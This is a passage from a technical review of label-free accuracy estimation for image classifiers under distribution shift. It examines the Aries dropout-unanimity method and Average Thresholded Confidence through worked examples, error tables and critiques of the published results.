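where bᵢ and mᵢ are specific to network i. Or it may mean that the same b and m apply to every network. In that case, one could fit the line on a few networks and use it to estimate the accuracy of a new one without any labels, or rank networks by their shares. If each network has its own line, every new network needs labelled data to determine it.

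Hu and colleagues fitted each network separately and never put all the points on one graph, so their study supports a line for each network but not a common line. The axes in Hu's thesis suggest that a common line would fit badly. If each line runs roughly from one corner of its graph to the other, then when 25% of predictions are highly confident, accuracy is about 57% for ResNet101 and about 48% for DenseNet121, even though both networks classify the same Tiny ImageNet pictures. The CIFAR-10 graphs differ even more, but that comparison is unreliable because the VGG16 graph is doubtful.

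There is no reason to expect different networks to share a line. Two networks can do so only if their values of a₁ and a₀ match or happen to differ in ways that offset each other, and these values depend on each network's design, training and response to dropout.

Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, found such differences with ensembles instead of dropout. They trained three types of network on handwritten digits and on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and added noise that turned up to 30% of the pixels white or black. For each prediction they measured the total uncertainty and the part of it that came from disagreement between ensemble members. The accuracy of a simple fully connected network was clearly related to total uncertainty on the CIFAR-10 pictures, but this pattern was weaker on the digits. In a convolutional network tested on CIFAR-10,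 both measures mattered equally. In a small transformer tested on the same pictures, accuracy rose as disagreement fell, but total uncertainty made no difference at a given level of disagreement. They concluded that the relation has to be calibrated for each network design and dataset.

A network that looks stable on its original test set won't necessarily keep its accuracy under shift. Kalita and Singh compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 to see whether a measure of consistency on clean pictures predicted how much accuracy each would lose under shift. The rank correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't count against the straight-line relation for a single network, because that relation uses the share of highly confident predictions on the shifted data.

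### How far four networks can go

Four networks and two image datasets are a small basis for a general rule. Even if the four were a random sample of all networks, finding a line in each would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the relation fails in about half of all networks. They are not a random sample, since all four are convolutional image classifiers. Hu and colleagues tested none of them on both datasets, so a difference between a CIFAR-10 line and a Tiny ImageNet line could come from the network or from the pictures. The 13 corrupted sets for each network are altered copies of the same 10,000 pictures, so they provide less information than 13 independent collections would.

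Hu and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled data collected in the wild would be a good further test, and they name models of program code as a possible next subject. They argue that their corruptions are diverse and that their networks include both overconfident and underconfident ones. The lines for the other three networks fit about equally well despite these differences, which counts in their favour. But this diversity doesn't address changes in the classes or in what the pictures show.

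No one appears to have independently replicated the four graphs. Larger tests on other networks mostly use output probabilities instead of unanimity. *AETTA* (2024) does estimate accuracy from disagreement between dropout passes, but it does so for networks that keep adapting during use, and it corrects for predictions skewed towards a few classes.

Replication is a wider problem in this field. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi and Abreu (2024) tried to rerun several recent methods for judging how reliable deployed networks are. They found it hard to reproduce the published results with the material the developers supplied, and even harder to apply the methods to other networks and data.

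A replication would have to measure both accuracy and agreement on many kinds of shift. *RobustSeiz* has a suitable design, though it tests seizure detectors and uses only five dropout passes. It compares each of 37 altered recording conditions with a clean run and classifies the outcome by how performance and certainty change. If both fall, the degradation is classed as honest. If performance falls while certainty stays the same, the failure is unflagged, and if certainty rises, it is overconfident. On a graph of share against accuracy, unflagged and overconfident failures would be the points far below the line.

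## Aries: estimating accuracy from the unanimous share

Aries estimates a network's accuracy on an unlabelled target set by averaging two estimates. It requires a network with dropout layers and a labelled reference set. On corrupted pictures, one estimate was nearly always too high and the other nearly always too low, and their average was usually within a percentage point of the true accuracy.

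### The bucket estimate and the share estimate

The bucket estimate relies on Finding 1, that a network is about equally accurate on pictures with the same label variation ratio. Aries sorts the reference pictures into buckets by this ratio. By default there are as many buckets as passes, so each bucket holds a single value: all 50 passes agree, 49 agree, and so on. The labels then give the network's accuracy in each bucket. Aries sorts the target pictures in the same way, which takes no labels, and applies the reference accuracies to them. If n_b of the N target pictures fall into bucket b, and A_b is the reference accuracy in that bucket, then

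bucket estimate = Σ_b (n_b / N) × A_b.

A pollster does the same calculation to estimate a town's vote from how each age group votes and how many people of each age live there.

The share estimate uses only the unanimous bucket. It is the product of accuracy and share ratio that already served to check the fit of the lines:

share estimate = reference accuracy × (target share / reference share).

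If the share is a tenth smaller on the target set, the estimated accuracy is a tenth lower too.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with three buckets, of which the highest stands in for the unanimous pictures:

| Bucket | Reference pictures | Reference accuracy (%) | Target pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| Middle | 300 | 70 | 400 |
| High agreement | 400 | 80 | 500 |

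If the network were as accurate in each bucket as it is on the reference set, it would label 180, 280 and 400 of the target pictures correctly. That is 860 out of 1,200, a bucket estimate of 71.67%. On the reference set, it labels 650 of 900 pictures correctly, or 72.22%. The high-agreement share is 400/900 on the reference set and 500/1,200 on the target set. Dividing the target share by the reference share gives 0.9375, so the share estimate is 0.9375 × 72.22% = 67.71%. Aries averages the two estimates and gives 69.69%.

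The printed version of this example gives 69.29% because of several mistakes. It weights the buckets by the reference counts, so its estimate of 72.22% is just the accuracy on the reference set. It then uses 70% for that same accuracy. Even with 70%, the share estimate should be 65.63%, not the printed 66.35%. Hu reprinted the example unchanged in his thesis. The algorithm as listed uses the target counts, so these mistakes don't affect the method.

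### Why the share estimate is usually too low

Call the unanimous share s, the accuracy on unanimous inputs a₁ and the accuracy on the rest a₀, as before. Suppose that a₁ and a₀ are the same in both sets and only the share changes. The true accuracy on the target set is then

a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) × s_target.

The reference accuracy is a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) × s_ref, and multiplying it by s_target / s_ref gives

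share estimate = a₀ × (s_target / s_ref) + (a₁ − a₀) × s_target.

Subtracting this from the true accuracy leaves

shortfall = a₀ × (1 − s_target / s_ref).

The share estimate is therefore too low by a₀ times the proportional fall in the share. On a graph of accuracy against share, the estimate is a straight line through the origin, so it gives an accuracy of zero when no prediction is unanimous. The real line starts at a₀, because a network still gets many of its less stable predictions right.

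In the earlier invented example, the network labels 98% of unanimous pictures and 60% of the others correctly. The unanimous share halves from 80% on dataset A, the reference set, to 40% on dataset C. The true accuracy on C is 75.2%, but the share estimate is 45.2%. The shortfall of 30 points is half the network's 60% accuracy on pictures that aren't unanimous.

If the share rises, the estimate is too high instead of too low, and may even exceed 100%. Swapping the easier and harder sets in this example gives a share estimate of 150.4%. VGG16 had a smaller error of this kind on blurred pictures, where its unanimous share was about 2% higher than on the clean ones and the share estimate was 93.25%, against a true accuracy of 91.78%.

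Finding 2 describes a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin. Fitting that line takes at least two points, and a single labelled set supplies only one. Another point would require labelled data from at least one shifted source, which the user of Aries doesn't have. Multiplying by the ratio of the shares in effect uses the origin as the second point.

### Why the bucket estimate is usually too high

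The bucket estimate has no such problem with a₀. If accuracy within every bucket stays the same, it is exact, whatever happens to the share. Its error is

Σ_b (n_b / N) × (A_b − A′_b),

where A′_b is the network's accuracy in bucket b on the target set. This is the average loss of accuracy among predictions with the same level of agreement.

Across the 13 corrupted sets, the bucket estimate was too high by an average of 7.09 points for ResNet101 and 8.83 points for DenseNet121. A prediction on which, for example, 45 of 50 passes agreed was therefore less reliable after corruption than before. This contradicts Finding 1 for shifted data far more clearly than the VGG16 counts on brightened pictures do. Corruption makes the passes disagree more often, which the bucket estimate reflects, but it also makes stable predictions wrong more often, which can't be seen in the bucket counts.

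In the published averages for all four networks, a little over half of the fall in accuracy showed up as a change in agreement. ResNet101's accuracy fell by 16.6 points between the clean pictures and the average corrupted set, while its bucket estimate fell by 9.5 points, or 57% as much. The figures for the other three networks are 54%, 58% and 59%.

### Results on thirteen corruptions

Hu and colleagues first tried Aries on the two random halves of the clean test pictures that they had used to check Finding 1. Every estimate was within 1.02 points of the true accuracy, and neither kind was consistently better.

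The corrupted sets are a harder test. The table shows how far accuracy fell below its level on the clean pictures, along with each method's average estimation error.

| Network | Average fall in accuracy (points) | Bucket estimate error | Share estimate error | Aries error | Largest Aries error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 4.9 | 2.32 | 1.68 | 0.50 | 1.54 |
| VGG16 | 2.2 | 0.95 | 2.62 | 0.87 | 2.60 |
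| ResNet101 | 16.6 | 7.09 | 7.17 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet121 | 21.3 | 8.83 | 7.43 | 0.79 | 2.49 |

The bucket estimate was too high in 48 of the 52 cases, and the share estimate was too low in 48. The average of the two estimates was closer to the true accuracy than either one in 42 cases. Its error ranged from 0.03 to 2.60 points across all 52 cases, with a mean of 0.61.

Averaging made a large difference for the two Tiny ImageNet networks but almost none for VGG16, because its bucket estimate alone had an average error of 0.95 points. VGG16's share estimate had an average error of 2.62 points, more than the 2.36 points from assuming that the network was as accurate as on clean pictures.

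### Whether the cancellation can be relied on

Aries takes the midpoint of its two estimates, so it is accurate when the true accuracy lies halfway between them. For ResNet101, the true accuracy was between 46% and 53% of the way from the bucket estimate down to the share estimate on all 13 sets. On brightened pictures, the bucket estimate was 4.48 points too high and the share estimate was 5.06 points too low. On pictures with altered contrast, both errors were larger but still nearly equal, at 10.76 and 10.83 points.

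The other three networks were less regular. Based on the averages, the true accuracy lay 54% of the way from the higher estimate to the lower one for DenseNet121, 58% for ResNet20 and 30% for VGG16. A weight of one half suits three of the four networks, but Hu and colleagues don't justify choosing it. They explain why the two estimates' errors have opposite signs, but not why the errors should be the same size.

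If we treat all the non-unanimous pictures as one bucket, the share estimate is lower than the bucket estimate by a₀ times the proportional fall in the share. Aries is then exact only if accuracy at a given level of agreement falls by half that amount. But a₀ and the share depend partly on the dropout settings, while the loss of accuracy depends on how the shift changes the network's mistakes. These quantities may change together when someone blurs or darkens the same photographs to different degrees, but there is no reason to expect the same relation after a change of camera, country or season.

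Two invented cases show how the estimate could fail. Both start from the network above, which is 98% accurate on unanimous pictures and 60% accurate on the others, with a unanimous share of 80% on the reference set.

In one case, the new pictures come from the same kinds of scene but include more hard ones, so the share drops to 40% while accuracy within each group stays the same. The bucket estimate is 75.2%, which is exactly right, but the share estimate is 45.2%. Aries's final estimate is 60.2%, which is 15 points too low because Finding 1 is true.

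In the other case, the network mistakes a new species for a familiar one, and all 50 passes agree on the wrong name. Accuracy on unanimous pictures drops to 78%, and the true overall accuracy is 74.4%. No picture changes bucket, so both estimates remain at 90.4%. They are now both too high, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

Mistakes of this second kind are hard to detect. In *A3Rank*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a photograph of a dog that a network labelled as a cat with a confidence of 0.97. Their method looks for such errors by comparing a network's prediction for a picture with its predictions for altered copies. It was much better at finding confident errors than five existing methods, including one based on dropout.

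A more cautious user could report the two estimates as a range instead of averaging them. The true accuracy lay between them in 45 of the 52 published cases, and at most 0.23 points outside in the other seven. For ResNet101 the range would be about 14 points wide, which better reflects what can be learned about that network from the unlabelled data than a single figure with an error of 0.27. The range would still fail in the second invented case, where its width is zero.

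### Passes and dropout rate

Hu and colleagues tested four values for the number of buckets. They set the number of passes equal to the number of buckets each time, so the test also changed how strict unanimity is. With 10, 50, 100 and 150 buckets, the average error over the 52 cases was 2.62, 0.61, 1.39 and 1.61 points respectively. Fifty was the best choice in 28 cases and 150 in 13. For DenseNet121 on pictures with altered contrast, the error was almost 10 points larger with 10 buckets than with 50. Ten was also the worst choice for ResNet20 but a relatively good one for VGG16, and there is no way to tell from the unlabelled data which number suits a given network.

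They also tried nine dropout rates. The average errors at six of them were:

| Dropout rate | ResNet20 | VGG16 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 0.40 | 4.75 | 1.52 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 0.4 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 3.98 | 1.87 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 5.95 | 16.05 | 3.34 | 1.04 |

The bias of the share estimate probably explains much of this. A higher dropout rate leaves fewer predictions unanimous. The pictures that remain unanimous are the easiest, and the others include many that the network gets right, so a₀ is higher. Corruption also tends to remove a larger proportion of the unanimous group when the test for unanimity is stricter. Both effects lower the share estimate. Aries therefore overestimates accuracy at a low dropout rate, where the share estimate is not low enough to offset the bucket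 estimate, and underestimates it at a high rate, where the share estimate is too low. Using more passes should have a similar effect to raising the dropout rate.

The errors in ResNet101's estimated accuracy on pictures with altered contrast fit this account. At rates from 0.1 to 0.7, they were 7.44, 5.24, 3.23, 1.29, 0.03, 1.44 and 3.10 points. The published errors are unsigned, but they look like an overestimate that shrinks steadily, reaches zero near 0.5 and becomes an underestimate. If so, a rate of 0.5 works best for this network because two biases happen to balance there, not because it measures distance from the decision boundary better. DenseNet121 fits the account less well because its error hardly depended on the rate.

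VGG16's error is unexpectedly low at a dropout rate of 0.5. On pictures with an elastic distortion, it grew steadily from 0.15 points at a rate of 0.1 to 3.28 at 0.4, fell to 0.08 at 0.5 and jumped to 6.66 at 0.6. On pictures with zoom blur, it was likewise 4.01, 0.81 and 8.01 points at rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Random variation between runs is too small to explain this, since each set has 10,000 pictures and the errors are averages over five repetitions. The main experiment may have used a different version or configuration of VGG16 from the study of dropout rates, which would also fit the mismatch between VGG16's published graph and its unanimous count. If VGG16's error at 0.5 had been midway between its errors at 0.4 and 0.6, it would have averaged about 2.7 points rather than 0.87, and the overall average for Aries would have been about 1.1 points rather than 0.61.

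### Mutants in place of dropout

Replacing the dropout passes with mutants (randomly altered copies of the network) raised the average error to 2.40 points for ResNet20 and 1.28 for VGG16. These errors are still tolerable, and the mutants did better than dropout in 10 of the 26 CIFAR-10 cases. On Tiny ImageNet, they did worse than dropout in every case, with average errors of 7.19 points for ResNet101 and 11.41 for DenseNet121.

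There may be an explanation other than the displaced decision boundaries that Hu and colleagues propose. On each of ResNet101's 13 corrupted sets, Aries with mutants had almost the same error as the bucket estimate alone had with dropout. The two errors differed by at most 0.32 points, and both were 7.80 on pictures with defocus blur. The share estimate may therefore have stopped lowering the average. The Tiny ImageNet mutants were also altered much less than the CIFAR-10 mutants, with a mutation ratio of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Mild alterations, like a low dropout rate, leave most predictions unanimous, so the share estimate's downward bias may be too small to cancel the bucket estimate's upward bias. This is a conjecture, because the published errors for mutants don't separate the two estimates.

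### Problems with the test design

The corrupted pictures are copies of the ones that provide the labels. Aries doesn't match a corrupted picture to its original, so the copying doesn't directly reveal any labels, but it does remove a source of error that every real user would face. A new collection of 10,000 pictures would differ from the old one by chance, even if both were drawn in the same way. At ResNet101's average accuracy, this chance variation alone gives a standard deviation of about half a point, almost twice Aries's error of 0.27 points, although changes in the bucket counts would reveal some of the difference.

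Hu and colleagues chose their recommended settings by comparing errors on the same 52 cases they use to show how accurate Aries is, so the figure of 0.61 points is for the best setting tried, not one fixed beforehand. This may not matter much for the dropout rate, because choosing the rate with the lowest average error on any three of the networks would have given 0.5 for the fourth each time. But this check depends on the published results at 0.5, including the odd ones for VGG16. The average error over the four networks was 1.03 points at a rate of 0.4 and 1.91 at 0.6. These figures may be a better guide to what a new user should expect under similarly mild corruption.

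The paper doesn't state which of the benchmark's five severity levels it used, but it probably used the lowest for CIFAR-10. ResNet20's accuracy averaged 82.5% over the 13 sets. Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10-C (severity 1)*, a page of collected results, lists 81.8% for an ordinary ResNet-20 at the lowest level, and Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10-C (severity 2)* lists 75.1% at the next. The comparison is rough because the networks and the choice of corruptions may differ. If CIFAR-10 was tested only at the lowest level, small errors in the accuracy estimates there are unsurprising. The Tiny ImageNet results are more impressive because accuracy fell much further.

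The CIFAR-10 data may also contain a mistake. The results for Gaussian noise are nearly identical to those for defocus blur. ResNet20's true accuracy was 87.20% on one and 87.22% on the other, and VGG16's was 91.78% on both. Yet shot noise, a similar kind of speckling, lowered ResNet20's accuracy to 78.96%, and on Tiny ImageNet the results for Gaussian noise and defocus blur differ clearly. The CIFAR-10 set labelled Gaussian noise may contain Gaussian blur, one of the benchmark's extra corruptions. If so, those two networks were tested on 12 distinct kinds of shift rather than 13, which would not change the overall result much.

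### Aries compared with other methods

In the first version of the paper, Hu and colleagues described Aries as, to their knowledge, the first technique for automatically estimating accuracy on unlabelled data. Deng and Zheng had already published two such methods. One counts the predictions whose output probability exceeds a fixed threshold, and the other, Meta-set, uses regression on feature distance. In the published version, Hu and colleagues compare Aries with both and report that it was better in 50 of 52 cases.

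Aries also takes less computation than Meta-set. In Hu's comparison, Meta-set required predictions on 1,000 altered datasets of 10,000 pictures each, or ten million predictions, before it could make an estimate. Aries needs 50 passes for each of 10,000 reference and 10,000 target pictures, or one million in all, and no further training. But Hu compared the two methods on corrupted copies of the reference pictures, not on separately collected datasets like those Deng and Zheng used.

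The obvious alternative is to label a few of the new pictures. Hu and colleagues compared Aries with three ways of choosing which ones, using between 50 and 180 labels:

- Random selection picks them by chance.
- Cross Entropy-based Sampling starts with a small random group and adds pictures so that the group resembles the whole set as closely as possible.
- Practical Accuracy Estimation sorts the pictures into clusters by the output of the network's last hidden layer and picks the most representative ones from each.

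Aries was the most accurate in 96 of 128 cases. It was also steadier. For ResNet20 on brightened pictures, Cross Entropy-based Sampling had an error of 0.01 to 2.44 points, depending on the number of labels, while Aries had an error of 0.25 points. Neither of the two more elaborate selection methods consistently beat random selection.

Estimates from samples this small are easy to beat because they vary widely. If a network's accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 50 random labels has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and one from 180 labels about 3 points. Matching Aries's average error of 0.61 points would require labeling more than 2,000 of the 10,000 pictures. Aries would save a lot of labeling if it stayed that accurate on new data.

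Whether it would is still uncertain, and the wider literature gives limited guidance. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey by Hu, Guo and colleagues of 90 papers on testing networks with few or no labels, found that the label-free methods deal mainly with image classification. It also criticised studies on the related task of finding wrongly labelled inputs, because 69% of them used only test data from the original source. Labelling a random sample avoids one difficulty, since the estimate's likely error depends only on the sample's size and the network's accuracy, not on the kind of shift. Fifty or 100 labels from a new site can't measure accuracy to within a point, but they would reveal an error of 15 points like those in the invented cases.

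## Setting a confidence threshold from labelled data

Unlike Aries, thresholding the output probability takes only one ordinary run of the network per picture. The simplest such estimator counts every prediction above a fixed probability as correct and the rest as wrong, so its estimate of accuracy is the share of predictions above the threshold. Hu and colleagues tested this rule at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on their 13 corrupted sets. The table shows its average errors in percentage points, next to those of Aries.

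| Network | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Aries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 8.14 | 3.98 | 2.16 | 0.50 |
| VGG16 | 6.11 | 3.67 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| ResNet101 | 50.82 | 56.12 | 56.50 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet121 | 8.83 | 12.64 | 20.67 | 0.79 |

ResNet101 fails at every threshold because it is severely underconfident and almost none of its predictions pass. It labelled 57.5% of the corrupted pictures correctly, but the errors imply that only about 7% of its predictions had a probability above 0.7 and about 1% above 0.9.

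Some of the published figures are doubtful. Two of ResNet101's errors at a threshold of 0.8 would require a share below zero or above 100%. DenseNet121's errors at 0.7 are identical to those of its bucket estimate on all 13 sets, which looks like a copying mistake. These figures don't affect the overall pattern, which is that 0.9 was the best of the three thresholds for both CIFAR-10 networks and the worst for both Tiny ImageNet networks.

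### Why no fixed threshold suits every network

Some wrong predictions lie above any threshold and some right ones lie below it. Sorting the predictions into these groups gives an equation that holds for any network and dataset:

share − accuracy = (wrong predictions above − right predictions below) / all predictions.

The share therefore equals accuracy only at a threshold where the two kinds of mistake balance. That threshold depends on how high the network's probabilities are. If doubling the network's scores lifts a prediction's probability past a threshold of 0.9, the prediction is counted as right instead of wrong, although the label hasn't changed.

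The best threshold can also differ between datasets for the same network. On compressed pictures, the error in ResNet20's estimated accuracy was 0.43 points at a threshold of 0.8 and 8.27 points at 0.9. On pixelated pictures, it was 5.18 points at 0.8 and 0.18 points at 0.9.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets the threshold separately for each network. It has four steps:

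1. Run the network on the labelled reference set and measure its accuracy.
2. Give each prediction a confidence score.
3. Choose the threshold t so that the share of reference inputs scoring above t equals the accuracy.
4. Run the network on the target set and report the share of inputs scoring above the same t.

If s(x) is the score of input x, steps 3 and 4 are

share of reference inputs with s(x) > t = reference accuracy,

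estimated target accuracy = share of target inputs with s(x) > t.

Garg and colleagues tried two scores. One is the highest output probability. The other is negative entropy, which uses the probabilities of all the classes:

s(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

Negative entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and lowest when all classes are equally likely. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, it is about −0.52.

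The highest probability and negative entropy can rank predictions differently. Suppose a network gives one picture probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, and gives another 0.6 for one class and 0.1 for each of four others. The highest probability is the same for both, but negative entropy is −0.67 for the first picture and −1.23 for the second, so the first prediction ranks as more confident by that score. With only two possible classes, the two scores always give the same ranking and therefore the same ATC estimate.

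ATC could also use the label variation ratio as its score. On the clean CIFAR-10 pictures, VGG16's unanimous share was lower than its accuracy, so ATC would accept some pictures on which fewer than 50 passes agreed. But a threshold on output probability may carry over to new data better than one on stability. Kalita and Singh built an alarm for distribution shift, chose its threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others. Its balanced accuracy was 0.94 with the highest output probability and 0.72 with stability under their six mild alterations (chance is 0.5).

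### An example with ten inputs

In this invented example, a network has labelled ten reference pictures and ten target pictures. The table sorts them by each picture's highest output probability. The last column would be unknown in practice.

| Reference probability | Reference label | Target probability | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.98 | right |
| 0.97 | right | 0.94 | right |
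| 0.95 | right | 0.90 | wrong |
| 0.91 | wrong | 0.83 | right |
| 0.88 | right | 0.76 | wrong |
| 0.82 | right | 0.65 | right |
| 0.74 | right | 0.61 | wrong |
| 0.66 | wrong | 0.55 | wrong |
| 0.58 | right | 0.48 | right |
| 0.45 | wrong | 0.41 | wrong |

The network's predictions are right for seven of the ten labelled pictures, so seven pictures must have a confidence above the threshold. Any threshold between 0.66 and 0.74 works, such as 0.70. One wrong prediction (0.91) is above it and one right prediction (0.58) is below it, which keeps the count at seven.

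Five of the ten target pictures score above 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. This is correct, because the two wrong predictions above the threshold offset the two right ones below it. The network's average confidence on these pictures is 71%, which would overestimate its accuracy by 21 points.

If the network had also misclassified the two target pictures it was most confident about, its accuracy would have been 30%. ATC would still have estimated 50%, because the probabilities would be the same.

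### What the match on the reference set leaves open

On the reference set, the share of predictions above the threshold equals accuracy by construction, for any network and any score, even a random one. If a network is 70% accurate on the reference set and each input gets a random score between 0 and 1, the threshold is set so that 70% of the reference inputs exceed it. About 70% of any target set will exceed it too, so the estimate will be close to the reference accuracy however hard the new data are.

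The match also extends to fresh data from the same source. Garg and colleagues proved a bound on the gap that depends on the number of reference inputs. With 10,000 reference inputs, the share and the accuracy on that source differ by at most about 3 percentage points with 95% probability. The bound accounts for sampling error but does not cover shifted data, so evidence that the share tracks accuracy has to come from how it behaves on target sets.

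ATC's estimate tracks accuracy there only if the threshold's two kinds of mistake stay in balance as the data change. The straight line for unanimous predictions depends on a different condition, that accuracy stays constant within each group. In the example, the network is right on six of the seven reference pictures above the threshold and one of the three below it. If those rates held on the target set, which has five pictures on each side of the threshold, the network's accuracy would be about 60%, and ATC's estimate of 50% would be too low.

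If the accuracy on each side of the threshold stays the same, ATC's estimate is too low whenever the share of predictions above the threshold falls. Its error then equals that of the share estimate in Aries, because the two formulas are the same when the reference share equals the reference accuracy. ATC therefore works on harder data only if predictions at a given level of confidence also become less reliable, and by the right amount. Such a decline is plausible, because corruption made predictions at a given level of agreement less reliable in Hu and colleagues' tests, but nothing guarantees that it will be the right size.

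### Temperature scaling

Garg and colleagues tested ATC with and without temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a network's calibration. It divides all of the network's class scores by one number, the temperature τ, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ).

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For example, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability for the scores 3, 1 and 0 from 0.84 to 0.63. The predicted label stays the same, so accuracy does too. Li and colleagues describe a version that sets the temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy on the labelled reference set.

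Scaling the probabilities can greatly change an estimate based on average confidence. It changes ATC's estimate only if it changes the ranking of the inputs. If all the probabilities fall but the ranking stays the same, the estimate does not change, because the threshold falls with them.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how pictures rank by top probability, and so can change ATC's estimate. Suppose one picture has the scores 2, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 0 and −10. Their top probabilities are 0.79 and 0.73, so the first ranks higher. At a temperature of τ = 2 they become 0.58 and 0.62, and the second ranks higher. This happens because a higher temperature shifts probability to the lower-scoring classes, and the first picture has two of these close enough to the top to matter, while the second has only one. With two classes the ranking never changes, so temperature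 scaling has no effect on ATC.

### The results of 2022

Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with true accuracy under several kinds of shift. Natural shifts come from real differences in how data was collected. The CIFAR-10 target was a newly collected test set, and the ImageNet targets were three such sets and a collection of sketches. They also used the 95 corrupted versions of each benchmark. The satellite images came from later years and various regions, the cell images from other laboratory batches, and the product reviews from new reviewers.

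The table gives average errors in percentage points before and after temperature scaling, with negative entropy as ATC's score. The image classifiers were DenseNet121 networks, except for a simpler network for handwritten digits. The review classifier was DistilBERT, a language model. Each figure is an average over four training runs.

| Shift | Average confidence, before | Average confidence, after | ATC, before | ATC, after |
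|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 9.88 | 6.89 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 16.50 | 11.91 | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, natural | 18.13 | 6.02 | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 24.62 | 8.51 | 2.61 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images | 33.53 | 12.84 | 3.02 | 2.72 |
| Cell images | 7.90 | 4.84 | 4.41 | 4.47 |
| Product reviews | 8.01 | 2.38 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| Handwritten digits | 21.17 | 14.81 | 3.14 | 3.50 |

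After scaling, ATC had a lower error in every row than average confidence and the three other methods. Its advantage over average confidence ranged from over 11 points for handwritten digits to less than half a point for cell images. The 12.84 for satellite images is unreliable because the result varied greatly between the four training runs. With another network, ResNet50, the errors on those images were 5.03 for average confidence and 2.22 for ATC.

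Temperature scaling greatly reduced the errors of average confidence, but it changed ATC's by less than half a point in six of the eight rows. The effect was larger on ImageNet. With negative entropy as the score, scaling cut ATC's error from 2.06 to 0.80 on the natural shifts but raised it from 2.61 to 4.89 on the corrupted pictures. ResNet50 showed the same reversal. With the highest probability as the score, scaling reduced the error on both kinds of shift, to 2.17 and 2.53. So the better score depended on the kind of shift, and a user without target labels can't tell which to choose.

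ATC did less well on some other tests. Its error was 7.14 points for a classifier of toxic comments. The choice of score and the temperature make no difference there because there are only two classes. In four tasks that group ImageNet's classes into broader ones, its error after temperature scaling ranged from 4.2 to 10.3 points even when the target pictures showed the same kinds of animal or object as the training pictures. The error was larger when they showed new kinds within the same broad classes.

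Garg and colleagues didn't report the error from simply assuming that accuracy had not changed. Where accuracy hardly falls, that assumption would also give a small error, so a small error is weak evidence that the method works.

### A model in which the threshold stays valid

Garg and colleagues analysed a simple artificial problem with two classes and two features to understand why one threshold might work on many datasets. The reliable feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and its size is equally likely to be any value between two fixed limits. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class only some of the time, as a grassy background might match the label "zebra". A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The sign of the total determines the predicted label, and its size determines the confidence.

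Suppose both weights are 1 and the size of the reliable feature ranges from 0.2 to 2.2. When the spurious feature agrees with the class, the total has a size of at least 1.2 and the label is right. When it disagrees, it subtracts 1 from the size of the reliable feature, and the label is wrong if that size is less than 1, as it is for 40% of the disagreeing inputs.

ATC then sets its threshold at a total of size 0.4, which is a probability of about 0.60. Every agreeing input lies above the threshold. The disagreeing inputs below it are those whose reliable feature is between 0.6 and 1.4, and they also make up 40% of all disagreeing inputs. The wrong predictions above the threshold (reliable feature between 0.2 and 0.6) are as numerous as the right ones below it (between 1.0 and 1.4).

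If the target data differ only in how often the spurious feature disagrees with the class, accuracy is 96% when it disagrees 10% of the time, 80% at 50%, and 64% at 90%. The thresholded share equals accuracy in each case, because the balance holds within the disagreeing group whatever its size. Confident predictions become less reliable as that group grows, as ATC requires.

The proof also shows that when the spurious feature has a positive weight, only the disagreeing inputs help to set the threshold, because all the errors are among them. If these inputs make up 10% of a reference set of 10,000, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 7 points with 95% probability.

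ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks enough. Suppose its upper limit falls from 2.2 to 1.2 and the spurious feature disagrees half the time. The network is then wrong on 80% of the disagreeing inputs, but only 60% of them lie below the threshold. True accuracy is 60%, while ATC estimates 70%. The shrinkage has removed some of the right predictions below the threshold and none of the wrong ones above it, so the two groups are no longer equal in size.

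With a smaller reduction, to an upper limit of 1.6, accuracy falls but ATC remains exact, because all the inputs removed were classified correctly and were above the threshold. In this example, the bias starts only when the limit drops below 1.4. The labelled reference set would not show which of these changes had taken place.

### Later methods that keep the threshold

Several newer methods change the score or the number of thresholds, but they still set each threshold so that the share of predictions passing or failing it matches the accuracy or error rate on labelled data. MOVAL, the method of Li and colleagues, has a separate threshold for each predicted class. Suppose the network is right on 90% of the reference pictures it labels as a common class and 60% of those it labels as a rare one. MOVAL sets the common class's threshold so that 90% of the first group pass, and the rare class's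 so that 60% of the second group pass. Separate thresholds allow for confidence that is too high on one of these kinds of class and too low on the other.

Li and colleagues tested this on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and a similar 100-class dataset, and on photographs of skin lesions from other institutions. Of the 197 shifted sets, 190 were synthetic corruptions. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points, and from 4.45 to 2.93 with temperature scaling. When the target set contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, the class-specific versions of the methods they tested still averaged 21.7 points of error, down from 27.0 for the originals.

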